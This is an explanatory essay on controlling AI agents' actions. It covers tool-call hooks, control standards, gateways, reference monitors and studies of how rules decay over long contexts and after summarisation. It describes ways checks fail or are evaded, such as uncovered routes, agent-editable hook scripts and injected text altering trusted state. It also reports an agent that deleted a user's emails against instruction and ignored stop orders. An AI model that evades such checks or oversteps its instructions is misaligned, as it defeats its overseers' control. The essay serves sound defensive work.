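In Claude Code, the hook that runs before a tool call is named `PreToolUse`. After the model produces the arguments for a call, the harness compares the tool's name with a pattern the operator has set to find which hooks apply. An email tool would probably come from a separate program connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving tools to agents. If the operator named that program "mail", the pattern would have to match `mcp__mail__send_email`.

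The harness then starts the operator's script and passes it the proposed call as JSON, a text format for structured data. Shortened, the email to the lawyer might look like this:

```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "mcp__mail__send_email",
  "tool_input": {
    "to": ["partner@lawfirm.example"],
    "subject": "Draft contract",
    "attachments": ["contract.docx"]
  }
}
```

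Because the recipient has a field of its own, the script can read the address directly instead of searching for it in a paragraph of text. It makes the same comparison as the `before_send_email` function and prints its answer:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "Recipient is outside example.com"
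  }
}
```

The harness reads the decision, drops the call and shows the model the reason. Nothing has reached the mail server. Anthropic documents several other answers that a script can give:

| Answer | What happens to the email |
|---|---|
| allow | The harness sends it without asking the employee |
| deny | The harness drops it and gives the model the reason |
| ask | The employee sees a prompt and decides |
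| defer | The run stops, and another program resumes it when an answer is ready |
| changed input | The harness sends an altered version |

A script that prints nothing does not approve the call, and the product then applies its usual permission rules. If several hooks match, the most restrictive answer applies, so a security team can add a hook knowing that a developer's hook cannot approve what theirs forbids. Crosley adds in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that a hook's "deny" holds even when the user has turned off permission prompts, but its "allow" cannot override a deny rule in the settings.

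Changing an action's input is useful but needs care. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* wraps an email tool in a check that can allow, transform or deny a message. A company might use a transform to remove an outside lawyer's address from the copy line and still send the email. Unless the harness also includes the change in the model's context, the agent will then report that the lawyer received a copy.

Asking a person to approve an action may stop very little. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's own data showed that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness. Still, an employee who has just asked the agent to email the lawyer will almost certainly click "yes", so a company that wants a real decision should send the prompt to somebody else.

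Other agents offer hooks like Claude Code's. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) finds them in OpenHands, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf.

### When the check itself breaks

A hook is a small program that can crash, hang or go missing. By default, Claude Code then shows an error and runs the tool call anyway. An operator who mistypes the path to the email script therefore has no protection, although the settings file appears to contain a rule. A script that exits with code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, does not block the call unless it has printed a valid "deny". To block by exit code alone, it must use code 2. Recent versions let the operator set `onFailure` to "block", which stops the call if the script fails or times out.

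*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system that handles failure in a similar way. Its agents write programs, another component scores them, and a hook prevents the agents from reading the scorer's source code, because even one look would compromise the test. If a hook rule crashes, the system logs the error, skips that rule and runs the others. One faulty rule therefore cannot disable the whole layer, but the system does not enforce that rule for that call.

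Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* takes the opposite approach and returns "deny" whenever the check has an error. This is the better default for the email rule, because delaying some mail until somebody repairs the check is better than risking the release of a contract that nobody can recall. Letting the action proceed after an error makes more sense for a hook that only tidies the formatting of code.

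### A shared standard and a gateway

Each product has its own hook format, so a company with three kinds of agent would have to write the email check three times. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to replace these formats with a common one. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates the standard's first public version to 27 May 2026. In September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open-source community that publishes security guidance for AI, announced that it had received the standard as a donation. Business Wire reported that Michael Bargury, one of the standard's creators, said at the launch that governance cannot rely on "wishful system prompts". Bargury and Fogel both work for companies with a commercial interest in agent security.

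ACS separates the agent from the program that judges its actions, called the Guardian. At fixed points in the run, the agent's software sends the Guardian a structured message, and the Guardian returns permit, deny, modify, ask or defer. These points include tool calls, memory reads and writes, and the start of a subagent (a second agent that takes on part of the first agent's task). *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that ACS leaves the content of the policy to the Guardian. The standard therefore gives a company a portable way to send a "deny" decision, but the company still has to write the email rule. The first version of ACS is a public preview. Microsoft has a separate specification with the same initials.

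In this arrangement, one program makes the decision and another carries it out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls them the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. Because the two are separate, a Guardian that would judge the lawyer's email correctly has no effect if the agent's software ignores its verdict or never requests one.

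A gateway enforces the rules on a separate server between the agent and its tools. Millstone and colleagues describe one that keeps the password for the service, so the agent never holds it. The gateway translates each request into a fixed form that identifies the agent, the operation, the resource and the arguments. The platform supplies the agent's identity, so an agent cannot impersonate another with looser rules.

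Two policies then apply: the data owner's policy sets the most that any agent may do, and a second policy for the particular agent can narrow that limit but never widen it. Every call is denied unless a rule from the owner makes it eligible to proceed. The gateway can also hold a call for outside approval, and it denies the call if approval doesn't come in time. When a permitted call returns data, the gateway removes forbidden records and fields before the agent reads the result. In the team's own trial, which covered reading and changing records but not email, forbidden outcomes fell from 57.6% of runs to 0.2%.

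For the email rule, a hook on `send_email` misses mail that the agent sends with a shell command. If only the gateway has the password to the company's mail server, a shell command that tries to send mail through that server fails. The agent could still upload the contract to a file-sharing site, because the gateway protects only the mail account.

### The reference monitor

These designs apply an idea from the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them might write hostile programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), James Anderson proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device. The monitor applies the same rule whether the program is hostile, mistaken or doing its job. This suits an agent, because it is hard to establish why an agent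 proposes to send an email.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies Anderson's three criteria for a monitor to agents. The system must invoke the monitor on every access, and the monitor must be tamper-proof and small enough for people to verify. The paper's monitor handles every tool call without using a model, and its verdict depends on a single string.

The email check easily meets the size requirement, since a colleague can read the whole function in a minute. Whether it is tamper-proof depends on where it is stored. If the script is in a project folder where the agent may edit files, the agent can rewrite it. Claude Code lets administrators define hooks in centrally managed settings, and an individual user's settings cannot switch those hooks off.

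Covering every access is the hardest requirement. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named it "complete mediation" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They also wanted a reliable way to identify who was making each request, which the platform-supplied identity in Millstone and colleagues' gateway is meant to provide. They warned against reusing an old decision after the permissions have changed, which can happen when a harness still applies an employee's "always allow" from last month. The same paper recommends refusing access unless a rule grants it, the default-deny approach that AWS and SANS also advise.

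It is easy to claim complete mediation prematurely. *GENESIS* (2026), which describes agents for research on 6G mobile networks, calls its hooks a "non-bypassable policy plane", but this can be true only for the events that the hooks cover. In Claude Code, for example, when a user mentions a file with the @ sign, the harness by default adds the file's contents to the context without a tool call, so no `PreToolUse` hook runs. Millstone and colleagues are more careful and list complete mediation as an assumption.

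### Why the length of the context makes no difference

Let c be the context and a the call that the model proposes. Let s be trusted state, meaning information that the check uses and that is stored outside the context, such as the list of domains the company owns. Then:

```
a = model(c)      the model reads the context and proposes a call
v = f(a, s)       the check reads the call and the trusted state
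```

The function f computes the verdict v from the proposed call a and the state s, without using the context. The context can affect the verdict only by changing which call the model proposes, or by changing the state if the agent can alter it. If the model proposes an email to `partner@lawfirm.example`, f returns "deny" whether the context holds 2,000 tokens or 200,000, even if a summary has dropped the rule or forty files separate the rule from the request.

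A rule in the system prompt, by contrast, is part of c, and its effect depends on how the model weighs it against everything else in c. A longer context gives the model more text to weigh against the rule, but the check still compares only a handful of addresses, so it takes the same time at turn 500 as at turn 5. The check uses no context tokens unless it returns a message.

The argument holds only if f is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same verdict, and the agent cannot write to s. Suppose the company relaxes the rule to allow any address in its contact list, and the agent has a tool for adding contacts. Text on a malicious web page could cause the agent to add an outsider to the list and then send the email. The check would approve the email because text in the context had changed the supposedly trusted state.

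The arguments that f reads must determine what happens, as the recipient's address does when the mail server delivers to it. The model can write anything in a field such as `purpose: "confirm a meeting"` without affecting delivery, so a check that relied on this field would still be relying on the model.

Trusted state can include facts about the run so far. The harness might set a flag when the agent opens a confidential file and refuse all outside messages from then on. Microsoft supports such checks by attaching labels to information and clearances to tools. The flag is a variable in a program, so it keeps its value when the context grows or is compacted. Checking a flag or a counter also avoids searching the full log of the run each time, which would get slower as the log grew.

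The check is also easy to test because it has so few inputs. An operator can try an internal address, an external one, an external one in the blind-copy field and one in capital letters, and the results will hold at any context length. A test of a system prompt measures how often the model follows it in contexts like those tested, and that rate may not hold in longer ones. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends automated tests for human approval as well. One confirms that the run halts before it has any outside effect, and another confirms that it resumes correctly whether the person approves or refuses.

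### How violations still get through

The invariance applies to the verdict on a given call. An operator cares about how many forbidden actions take effect, and that depends on the agent too:

```
violations that take effect = violations proposed × share the check misses
```

Suppose that in short tasks the agent tries to send a document outside the company in 1% of runs, and that 5% of those attempts use a route the check does not cover, such as a file-sharing site. Documents then get out in 5 of every 10,000 runs. If the agent tries this in 30% of runs in long tasks, and the check still misses 5% of attempts, documents get out in 150 of every 10,000 runs.

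These invented figures show how an operator could misread the argument. The check stops 95% of attempts in both cases and gives the same result for any particular call. Yet thirty times as many documents leave the company, because the length of the context changes how often the agent makes these attempts, even though it doesn't affect the check.

The share of attempts that take an uncovered route may not stay at 5% either, because an agent that cannot email the contract may look for another way to deliver it. At 10%, the result for long tasks would be 3% of runs. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* states that an agent must not get around a denial through another tool or agent, but something has to enforce that rule too. Claude Code helps by running the same hooks inside subagents, so handing the email to a subagent does not avoid the check.

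If the check covered every route, the missed share would be zero, and repeated attempts would never produce a violation. An agent that proposed forbidden emails in 30% of its runs would still be a poor assistant, because employees would have to deal with the blocked tasks. The operator would therefore have good reason to improve the prompt.

### Checks made by a second model

Some rules require interpretation, such as the exception for confirming a meeting. For these, Claude Code offers two kinds of hook that consult a model. A prompt hook sends the proposed call and the operator's instructions to a Claude model, which answers yes or no. An agent hook, which Anthropic describes as experimental, starts a subagent that can read files for up to 50 turns before it answers.

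If the second model reads only the proposed email, the length of the main context still does not affect its verdict, but the verdict may vary for other reasons. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) cites experiments in which models produced different outputs on repeated runs, even with settings meant to prevent this. The causes include small numerical effects and the way servers group requests. The email may also contain an attacker's words that the first model copied into it.

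A second model that reads the whole transcript has none of this immunity. Its verdict is v = g(a, c), so the context is an input. It has to find the relevant facts among the same 200,000 tokens as the agent, and it may be unreliable for the same reasons. It also reads any instruction that an attacker hid in an email. The operator pays for it to process the transcript at every check, and each check costs more as the transcript grows.

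Operators can end up with such a check without intending to. Claude Code passes hooks the location of the transcript file, according to a copy of the reference on jaan.to, and an agent hook can open files, so it could read the transcript. Fogel explains that under ACS the Guardian can receive earlier turns. Two products can therefore both comply with ACS when only one has a check that is independent of the context.

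Sometimes a check needs a fact from the conversation, such as a manager's approval to email the lawyer. The operator can record the approval in trusted state, where ordinary code can read it, instead of sending the transcript to a judge. Millstone and colleagues require approvals to come through a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge. For rules that still need judgement, the operator can run a code check and a model check on the same call. Claude Code gives "deny" priority over every other answer, so the model check can block an email that the code would allow but can't release one that the code forbids.

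### What the agent reads after a denial

A denial also works as a well-timed reminder. The message "Recipient is outside example.com" arrives just after the model has tried to break the rule, and it is at the end of the context when the model chooses its next step. If the agent never proposes a forbidden email during a run, the context contains no such messages.

Designers disagree about how much the message should reveal. Claude Code passes on the hook's reason, so a cooperative agent can send the contract to the company's own legal team instead. But a manipulated agent can learn from the same reason exactly which condition it has to get around. Millstone and colleagues therefore report only that the action failed, without naming the policy or explaining the decision. This makes sense when the policy is secret, as a fraud rule might be. Every employee already knows the email rule, so hiding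 the reason would gain little, and the agent might keep retrying an email that can never go out.

The message can go to the user instead of the model. When a prompt hook denies a call, Claude Code by default ends the turn and shows the user the reason. The employee can then raise the question of the lawyer with someone who has the authority to make an exception.

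## Does a rule weaken as the context grows?

A check on `send_email` gives the same result at any context length, but a rule in the system prompt works only if the model keeps following it. The dilution hypothesis is that the model follows the rule less reliably as files and messages accumulate, even if the rule is still in the context word for word.

Long runs produce more violations even without dilution, because small risks add up over many situations, as they did for the model that followed the rule 99.9% of the time. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. If the chance of a violation at each opportunity never falls below ε, the chance of at least one in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, whatever the length of the context. Dilution is the claim that ε also rises as the context grows. A forbidden email in an agent's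 third hour is therefore weak evidence for dilution, because the agent has had many more chances to send one by then.

### A toy calculation

The usual explanation for dilution is attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier text. Before generating each token, the model scores the tokens already in the context for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. A longer context divides that total among more tokens.

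Suppose the rules take up n tokens, and each scores higher by s than each of the m other tokens. The rules' share of attention is then

```
share = n·eˢ / (n·eˢ + m)
```

For 500 tokens of rules, the share changes as follows when the whole context grows from 2,639 to 35,000 tokens:

| Score advantage | Share at 2,639 tokens | Share at 35,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 19% | 1.4% |
| s = 3 | 82% | 23% |

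At s = 0, each rule token gets the same weight as any other token. At s = 3, it gets about 20 times the weight, but the rules' share still falls by almost three-quarters.

These numbers are only an illustration. The calculation keeps s fixed, but training can make a model score rules higher when there is more text around them. With sixteen times as much other text, s would only have to rise from 3 to about 5.8 to keep the share at 82%. A real model also repeats this calculation in many components, called attention heads, and some may give the rules a large share while others give them almost none.

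Shen and colleagues add that new text can change the scores, so the arithmetic alone doesn't prove that the share must fall. They also warn that attention is not the same as compliance. A rule that receives 1.4% of the attention might still stop an agent from sending an email. *StateGate* (2026), which describes a way to write prompts for agents with long chains of steps, assumes that the chance of an agent acting on an instruction tends to zero as the context grows. Its results on compliance follow from that assumption, so they are not evidence for it.

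*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), an early study of how models drift from their instructions, measured the share of attention going to the system prompt. That share stayed almost level while the model generated a reply, then dropped significantly from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, the share would have fallen with every token. The paper reports that drift and falling attention occurred together, but does not claim to prove that one caused the other.

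People also cite the "lost in the middle" experiments (Liu et al., 2024), in which models answered questions best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle. But a system prompt is at the beginning, so this result is mildly encouraging for rules placed there. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, also notes that a standing rule differs from an answer the model has to look up. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) makes a related distinction between recalling a constraint and applying it. An agent that can recite the email policy at turn 100 may still break it, so asking it to recite the policy is a poor test of whether it will follow it.

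### Gamage's test of prohibitions and requirements

Gamage (2026) argues in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that prohibitions weaken as a conversation gets longer, while requirements persist. If this is right, the email rule would weaken too, because it is a prohibition.

The study covers 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, a model used simulated tools to investigate a fault in a fictional web application. At turn 2 (a turn here is one user message and the model's response), the model read a policy file containing eight formatting rules. Three required every response to open with "STATUS:", close with an audit tag and include an incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

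After a few specific requests, the user told the model to continue. Then, at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked that report against all eight rules. Gamage ran about 30 trials for each combination of model, turn and condition.

In one condition the model had only its three basic tools. In another, Gamage added definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. A padding condition replaced these with definitions of neutral monitoring tools, to separate the effect of length from that of content. Gamage tested only two models in the padding condition, and those 360 trials appear to be missing from the total of 4,416, since the paper's counts for individual models add up to 4,776.

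The most striking results come from Mistral Large 3 without added tool definitions:

| Turn | No bullet points | No code blocks | Includes incident number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 93% | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 73% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 77% | 100% |
| 20 | 27% | 80% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 53% | 100% |

By turn 25, the model was breaking the rule against bullet points in four out of five reports, even though nobody was attacking it or asking for bullet points. It still included the incident number every time.

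Gamage's other results support a much narrower claim than the paper's title. Most of the decline was in compliance with the bullet-point rule. In Qwen 3.5 without added definitions, compliance with that rule fell from 60% to 10%, but compliance with each of the other prohibitions never fell below 90%. In Mistral, compliance with the code-block rule also fell, but compliance with the remaining three rules stayed at 87% or higher. Nemotron 120B's compliance with the bullet-point rule varied between 43% and 77% with no clear trend. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of its 363 trials.

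A model tends to use bullet points in a detailed incident report, so the rule against bullet points goes against a strong habit, unlike the ban on "however". The email rule could resemble either one, because an agent has little reason to email an outsider until an employee asks it to, and then it may be strongly inclined to do so.

Not all the requirements held either. Without added definitions, Qwen included the closing audit tag in fewer than half its reports at every depth. Nemotron's use of the incident number rose from 37% at turn 5 to 100% at turn 25. Gamage suggests that a model may copy its own earlier replies, so each reply that includes the incident number makes the next more likely to include it. Avoiding bullet points gives the model no such example to copy, though using them does. Gamage acknowledges that this copying may have exaggerated the decay and that the experiment cannot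 distinguish copying from fading attention.

Agents can also follow one of the two kinds of rule less often than the other before a conversation gets long. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on the rules of open-source projects without varying context length. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but never followed rules that required them to withhold a contribution or leave a step to a human. But they rarely opened the main policy file, so in many cases they had probably never read the rules they broke.

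For Gamage's other eight models, the results show only whether a report broke any of the eight rules. Without added definitions, Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate over the six depths was 16, 10, 20, 20, 30 and 27%, and GPT-4.1's was 10, 17, 17, 7, 33 and 3%. Neither rose steadily. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in almost every trial even at turn 5, so any decay would be hard to detect. Two older models got much worse. Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate rose from 23% to 70%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 3% to 47%.

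Gamage reports p < 10⁻³³ for the Mistral result, but that value comes from a test of whether prohibitions fail more often than requirements overall. The claim about decay is that this gap widens with depth, and a separate test of that gives a much weaker p = 0.040. Gamage also states in several places that the overall gap reaches p < 10⁻⁹ in all three affected models, but the paper's detailed results give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for Nemotron and 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ for Qwen.

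These numbers also may not apply directly to a system prompt. Gamage describes the rules as system-prompt instructions, but the model read them in a file returned by a tool. Tool results have the least authority in the instruction hierarchy, so the same rules might have held up better in the system prompt.

### Token count or content?

Gamage attributes the decay to attention dilution. In a regression on 4,004 trials, failures increased with the number of tokens in the context, and the number of turns added almost nothing to the prediction. This result fits the toy calculation.

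The padding condition is evidence against length as the cause. The neutral definitions were slightly longer than the cloud-computing ones, so they should have done at least as much harm if length were responsible. But they produced only 38% of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. The regression may be misleading because the cloud definitions account for many of the extra tokens, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of content.

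The results for Mistral are also hard to explain by length. At turn 5, the ten thousand extra tokens of cloud definitions reduced its compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50%. But at every depth from turn 10 onwards, it complied at least as often with the definitions as without them, even though compliance was falling as the conversation went on.

The attention formula is consistent with this if text about cloud tools scores higher than neutral text and so takes a larger share of attention away from the rules. In that case, though, the number of tokens alone is a poor predictor of when a rule will fail.

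### The proposed reminder interval

Gamage proposes a "safe turn depth" for deciding when to repeat a rule. It is the turn at which compliance falls to 50%, estimated by drawing a straight line between the depths tested. For Qwen and the bullet-point rule, compliance was 18 out of 30 at turn 5 and 11 out of 30 at turn 10, so the halfway mark of 15 comes at

```
5 + (18 − 15) / (18 − 11) × 5 ≈ 7.1 turns
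```

Mistral's value is 10.6. Gamage therefore recommends repeating the rules at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral.

Gamage defines safe depth using the trials with added cloud definitions, but Qwen's value of 7.1 matches the trials without them. With the definitions, Qwen's compliance was already down to 10% at turn 5, so it has no safe depth in the range tested. Nemotron's value is "more than 25", which should mean that its compliance never fell below 50%, but with the definitions it was below 50% at every depth.

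"Safe" is also too generous a word for the point where the agent breaks the email rule half the time. Mistral ignored the bullet-point rule in 27% of reports at turn 5, so a reminder every ten turns could leave a high failure rate even if each reminder worked perfectly. More frequent reminders would use more tokens.

According to the abstract, repeating the rules before the safe turn depth "restores compliance", but none of the experiment's conditions repeated them. Gamage inferred the interval from the decay curves. It's a reasonable hypothesis, but an operator who adopts the figure of 7 or 10 turns should know that nobody has tested it in this setting.

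### Rules on real actions

Shen and colleagues ran a test much closer to the email rule. They gave agents simulated tools for tasks in six areas, including email, finance and files. In one of their 103 scenarios, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. The two then have a long, harmless conversation about Japanese literature and architecture. Finally, the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file, and a program checks whether the agent made the backup first.

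The researchers compared this with a version that had no long conversation in between, and with one in which the final request repeated the rule. The rule itself stayed in the context every time. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule:

| Model | Short history | Long history | Long history, rule repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 1.0% |
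| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 31.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 25.0% | 17.5% |

This is the best evidence here that a model can become less likely to follow a rule about actions while the rule is still in its context. The long conversations contained only about 6,000 tokens, far below the context limit of any of these models. Repeating the specific rule removed almost all the added risk in most of the models.

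A general reminder to follow every requirement that was still valid lowered Qwen3.5-4B's violation rate only from 31.1% to 28.0%. A system that found the relevant rule and restated it lowered the rate to 4.3%, and a program that checked each action instead lowered it to 2.1%. The program still missed some violations, partly because it depended on a model to recognise the rule and translate it into code.

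Length may not fully explain these results. The long conversations also changed the subject, and the final request mentioned the deletion but not its condition, so a model might have concluded that the user no longer wanted a backup. The experiment tested only one long setting, so it cannot show whether 60,000 tokens would be worse than 6,000. The rules also came from a user's message about one task, and a model may be less likely to overlook an operator's standing rule in the system prompt.

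The results conflict with a simple reading of Gamage's claim, under which the requirement to make a backup should have survived. It may have failed because the conversation about Japan gave the agent no reason to practise it, whereas Gamage's models could copy the incident number from one reply to the next.

### Evidence from longer runs

If models copy their own behaviour, the content of the history may matter more than its length. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents in the system prompt to maximise profits in a simulated stock market. Over 30 steps, the agents received messages and news pressing them to favour low-emission companies instead. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the system prompt's goal, apart from minor fluctuations.

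The researchers then had the other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several models that had resisted the pressure on their own continued its mistakes, even though the system prompt still stated the correct goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently in this test. By analogy, an agent that has already sent one contract to an outside lawyer may be more likely to send another, even in a short context.

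In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of length and content more directly. They took real coding sessions and asked models unrelated questions at different points, such as which programming language they liked best. Models that would normally say they have no preferences sometimes named a favourite. In 17 of 23 models, the usual assistant manner was noticeably weaker after a real session than after meaningless filler of the same length. The change often appeared at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily from there. One short inserted exchange usually reversed it, but results with control messages suggested that the interruption itself may have caused part of the reversal.

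That study measured a trained manner of speaking, which may not behave like a written rule. McMillan tested a written rule in 1,650 sessions with Claude Code. The rule, in the project's rule file, required the agent to begin every new function with a particular comment. Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect on compliance, and the statistical analysis provided evidence that there was none. Moving the rule within the file had no detectable effect either, but the data were too weak to rule one out. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) also says that length and position have made no difference, but its only source for this is one earlier study, so it should not count as a second measurement.

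Within a session, however, the odds of including the comment fell by about 5.6% with each function the agent wrote. If that rate were constant, an agent that started at 95% would be at about 89% by its fifteenth function. But the fall was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions, which doesn't look much like steady dilution. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data.

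*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a similar fall in a deployed agent that guided people through reflection exercises. The agent was instructed to keep its replies to two sentences, and it did so in 82% of replies early in a session and 62% after the fifteenth turn. The exercises also became more demanding, which may explain the longer replies late in a session.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) concludes that the number of steps matters more than context length. Mittal tested nine mostly older models on tracking account balances, editing strings and similar exercises. Their success fell as the number of steps rose. Shortening the context made it fall faster, though this also removed some of the models' earlier work. But Mittal measured whether the models got the right answer, not whether they followed a rule.

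Few experiments go far beyond these lengths. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to harmful requests and measured how often agents refused them. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the main text. GPT-5's rate was high and did not fall. These refusals came from training rather than an operator's rule. Grok 4 Fast also could no longer complete even harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so a model at that length may be failing to make sense of its input.

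None of these experiments tested whether a recent model with more than 100,000 tokens of real work in its context follows a system prompt rule that forbids a tool call. An operator can test this for a particular agent by adapting Ding and colleagues' method. The harness copies a real session at several points, adds to each copy the employee's request to email the contract, and records whether the model proposes the email. The copies run no tools and don't affect the original session. Running the same request after filler of equal length would help to separate the effect of length from that of content. The operator would need many runs, because even 100 without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

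## What happens to rules when the history is summarised?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent, which ran on her Mac mini through an open-source program called OpenClaw, began deleting messages without waiting. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on, so she ran to the computer and shut it down. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt* reports that the agent deleted or archived over 200 emails.

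Yue blamed compaction in a post that Willison reproduces. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

If Yue is right, the cause was compaction rather than dilution. Compaction may have removed the rule from the context entirely, in which case even a perfectly obedient model could not follow it.

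Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her, while TechRadar's opinion piece, by an employee of a company that sells AI agent software, treats it as fact. Yue was less certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She wrote that she might have missed one, and "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

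Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, which were only minutes old. The harness may not have passed them to the model in time. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. That reply is weak evidence against her account, because her question had just repeated the instruction. The exact context the model received before the first deletion would show whether the instruction was still there, but her screenshots show only the chat.

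### Chen's experiment

Chen tested this kind of failure in nine controlled scenarios. Each starts with a rule, continues with a long stretch of harmless work, and ends with a request that would break the rule. The final request includes everything the agent needs to carry it out, so an agent that declines is probably following the rule, not declining because it lacks a detail such as an address. A program then checks the agent's tool call, which is never executed, for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the company's domain.

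Let H be the history before the final request r, C(H) the compacted history, and v(M, x) the probability that model M breaks the rule when its context is x. Chen measures

```
decay = v(M, C(H) + r) − v(M, H + r)
```

The model and the request are the same in both terms, so any difference comes from compaction. Chen also ran the scenarios without stating any rule, to see what each model would do by default. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the rule:

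| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Chen divided the study's 1,323 runs among seven conditions, some of which involved an attacker, so each percentage for a single model comes from only 27 runs and each overall percentage from 189. A larger repeat with five of the models found a similar effect, with compaction raising the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

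Chen points out that DeepSeek broke the rules in 16 runs after compaction, compared with 10 when it had been given no rules, and suggests that a summary can leave out the rule while making the pending task look normal. That may be right, but the difference could easily be chance. Across all seven models, there were fewer violations after compaction than when no rule was given, as one would expect if some of the summaries kept the rule.

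### Whether the summary kept the rule

To find out why violations rose, Chen had another model judge whether each compacted context still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the context still contained it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These figures include runs where an attacker interfered. Chen also had three models judge 81 runs with ordinary compaction and took their majority vote. The violation rates were almost the same, at 0% with the rule and 40% without it.

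Pairs of judges agreed on only 62% to 83% of cases, and one judge was useless because it marked every rule as missing. But a keyword search, which needs no judge, gave 1% and 43%.

An agent that has lost the rule behaves roughly as if it had never received it. The rate is nearer to 40% than to 100% because, even with no rule, the models declined or avoided the forbidden action about half the time.

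The summaries that left out the rule might also have been worse in other ways, so Chen took summaries that omitted it and put it back, using GLM-5.1. The agent had broken the rule in 60% of runs without it, and violations fell to zero once it was restored. This is the most convincing result in the study, because nothing else in the summaries had changed.

GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone does not explain its violations after compaction. Dilution may still happen, since Shen and colleagues found some violations in conversations of about this length with the rule still in the context.

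Chen then used one model to write the summary and another to act on it. Each figure below is the percentage of violations in 15 runs, all with company rules like the one on email:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the failure depends on the model that writes the summary, not the one that acts. There is good evidence that the summarising model matters. GLM looked immune in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in more than half its runs when it worked from another model's summary. Chen goes too far in ruling out the acting model, though, because with DeepSeek's summaries the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. Still, a company that uses a cheaper model to write its summaries should test that model too,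 however well the main one follows rules.

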